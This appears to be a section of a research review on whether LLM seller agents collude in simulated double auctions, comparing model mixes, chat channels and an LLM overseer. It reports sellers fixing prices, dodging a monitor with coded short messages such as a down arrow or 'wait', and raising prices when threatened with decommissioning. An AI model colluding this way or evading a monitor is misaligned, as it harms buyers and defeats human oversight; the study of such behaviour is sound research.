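Their list of possible signs of silent collusion includes sellers that lower their asks by one cent when trade stalls. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this sign in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. They ran double auctions without messages in which all 22 traders used the same model, with ten runs for each of three models. Because the traders had different costs and values, the market has a well-defined competitive price of $2.00, at which six trades take place. The table shows the averages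 for the fifth round, which was the last, next to those from a 1962 experiment with human traders.

| Traders | Price | Trades |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.24 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.13 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.82 | 3.5 |
| Humans | 2.03 | 6 |

Prices landed both above and below the competitive level, so a general habit of collusion among sellers can't explain them. Buyers and sellers both commonly changed their offers by one cent. GPT-5.4 traders kept improving their offers by a cent until the round ended, and many profitable trades never took place. A one-cent cut may therefore be ordinary haggling. Struski and colleagues warn against attributing high prices to collusion before showing that the same models would reach the competitive price without it.

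### GPT-4.1 and Claude sellers in one market

Agrawal and colleagues compared a group of five GPT-4.1 sellers, a group of five Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, and a group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers. The buyers were a mix of both models in all three groups. The researchers ran 10 sessions per condition for the study's other main comparison, with and without messages, but they don't report how many they ran for this one.

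| Sellers | Average trade price (95% interval) | Total seller profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.44 (89.57 to 93.22) | 603 (474 to 746) |
| Mixed | 89.37 (87.82 to 90.97) | 638 (452 to 812) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.63 (86.33 to 90.97) | 536 (463 to 613) |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that mixed groups are not always less prone to collusion than single-model groups. They also found that Claude sellers more readily accepted lower prices to secure a trade with buyers, while GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more with each other.

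The mixed group's baseline, weighted by the number of sellers, is a price of 90.32 and a profit of 576. The mixed group's price was about a dollar lower and its profit 62 higher. The intervals overlap too much for either difference to be reliable, so the results are compatible with mixing having no effect or a small effect in either direction.

The mixed group's higher profit doesn't show that its cartel was stronger. If every seller had sold a lot in every round at $90, they would have earned 1,500 in total. The actual profits imply that the GPT-4.1 group sold only about 53 of the 150 possible lots and the mixed group about 68. Claude's willingness to compromise probably helped the mixed group close more deals, which also benefited buyers.

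Each seller in the mixed group still had at least one copy of itself among its rivals. The result is hard to compare with the pricing experiments mainly because the sellers could talk to each other.

### Whether bidders can send messages

In the basic version of Agrawal and colleagues' market, each seller can send one message per round to all the other sellers. The two GPT-4 bidders could not exchange messages, and neither could the models from four developers in Lee's pricing markets. The argument that copies of a model find a common price more easily applies only when sellers can't communicate. If they can, one seller can propose a price, and a different model can understand the proposal as well as a copy can. A mixed group that keeps prices high while exchanging messages is therefore weak evidence about what the same group would do without them.

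Agrawal and colleagues tested the effect of messages only with GPT-4.1 sellers:

| Condition | Average trade price | Total seller profit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages, with an overseer | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the CEO | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, with both | 96.16 | 450 |

Sellers with a chat channel had clearly higher coordination scores. Asks from sellers without one were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds. The gap in trade prices is less certain because the intervals overlap. The scorer did not read the messages, but the scores still don't fully separate unspoken intentions from open agreements, since sellers also discuss their agreements in their private notes. Sellers with the channel held out for higher prices and sold less, and they did not earn more.

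The overseer was another language model that read the messages. The sellers had been warned that it could get their trading license revoked. If it found a high level of collusion, the software limited every later message to five characters. Some sellers then tried to coordinate with a down arrow or the word "wait". Prices fell, but either the warning or the shorter messages could have caused this.

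The CEO's message threatened to decommission sellers that did not maintain healthy margins. It raised prices far more than the chat channel did, even with an overseer present. But it also changed the task by telling sellers that the company was tracking the average price of their trades, not their total profit.

Cahyono repeated the version with messages and pressure from the CEO in five sessions with the newer GPT-6-Luna. After 20 rounds, only one session had a price above $92. Cahyono then continued each session for ten rounds under several conditions, and prices did not move in any of them, even after Cahyono removed the pressure and erased the sellers' memories and chat. The sellers looked up the last price in the public trade record and asked for the same price. A shared price can therefore persist without messages, but its persistence is not evidence of collusion in a market where sellers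 gain nothing by undercutting.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a benchmark posted on LessWrong in 2025, used an auction in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could chat. OpenAI's o3 model then read the logs and gave "illegality" scores out of 10. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

Those scores are some evidence of how readily each model proposes price fixing when it has a chat channel, although o3 was also one of the models tested. They don't show how readily the models coordinate silently. Even in the runs that blocked messages between sellers, the sellers could make deals with buyers. A model that never wrote about prices but always matched its rivals' high asks could get a low score even though buyers paid just as much.
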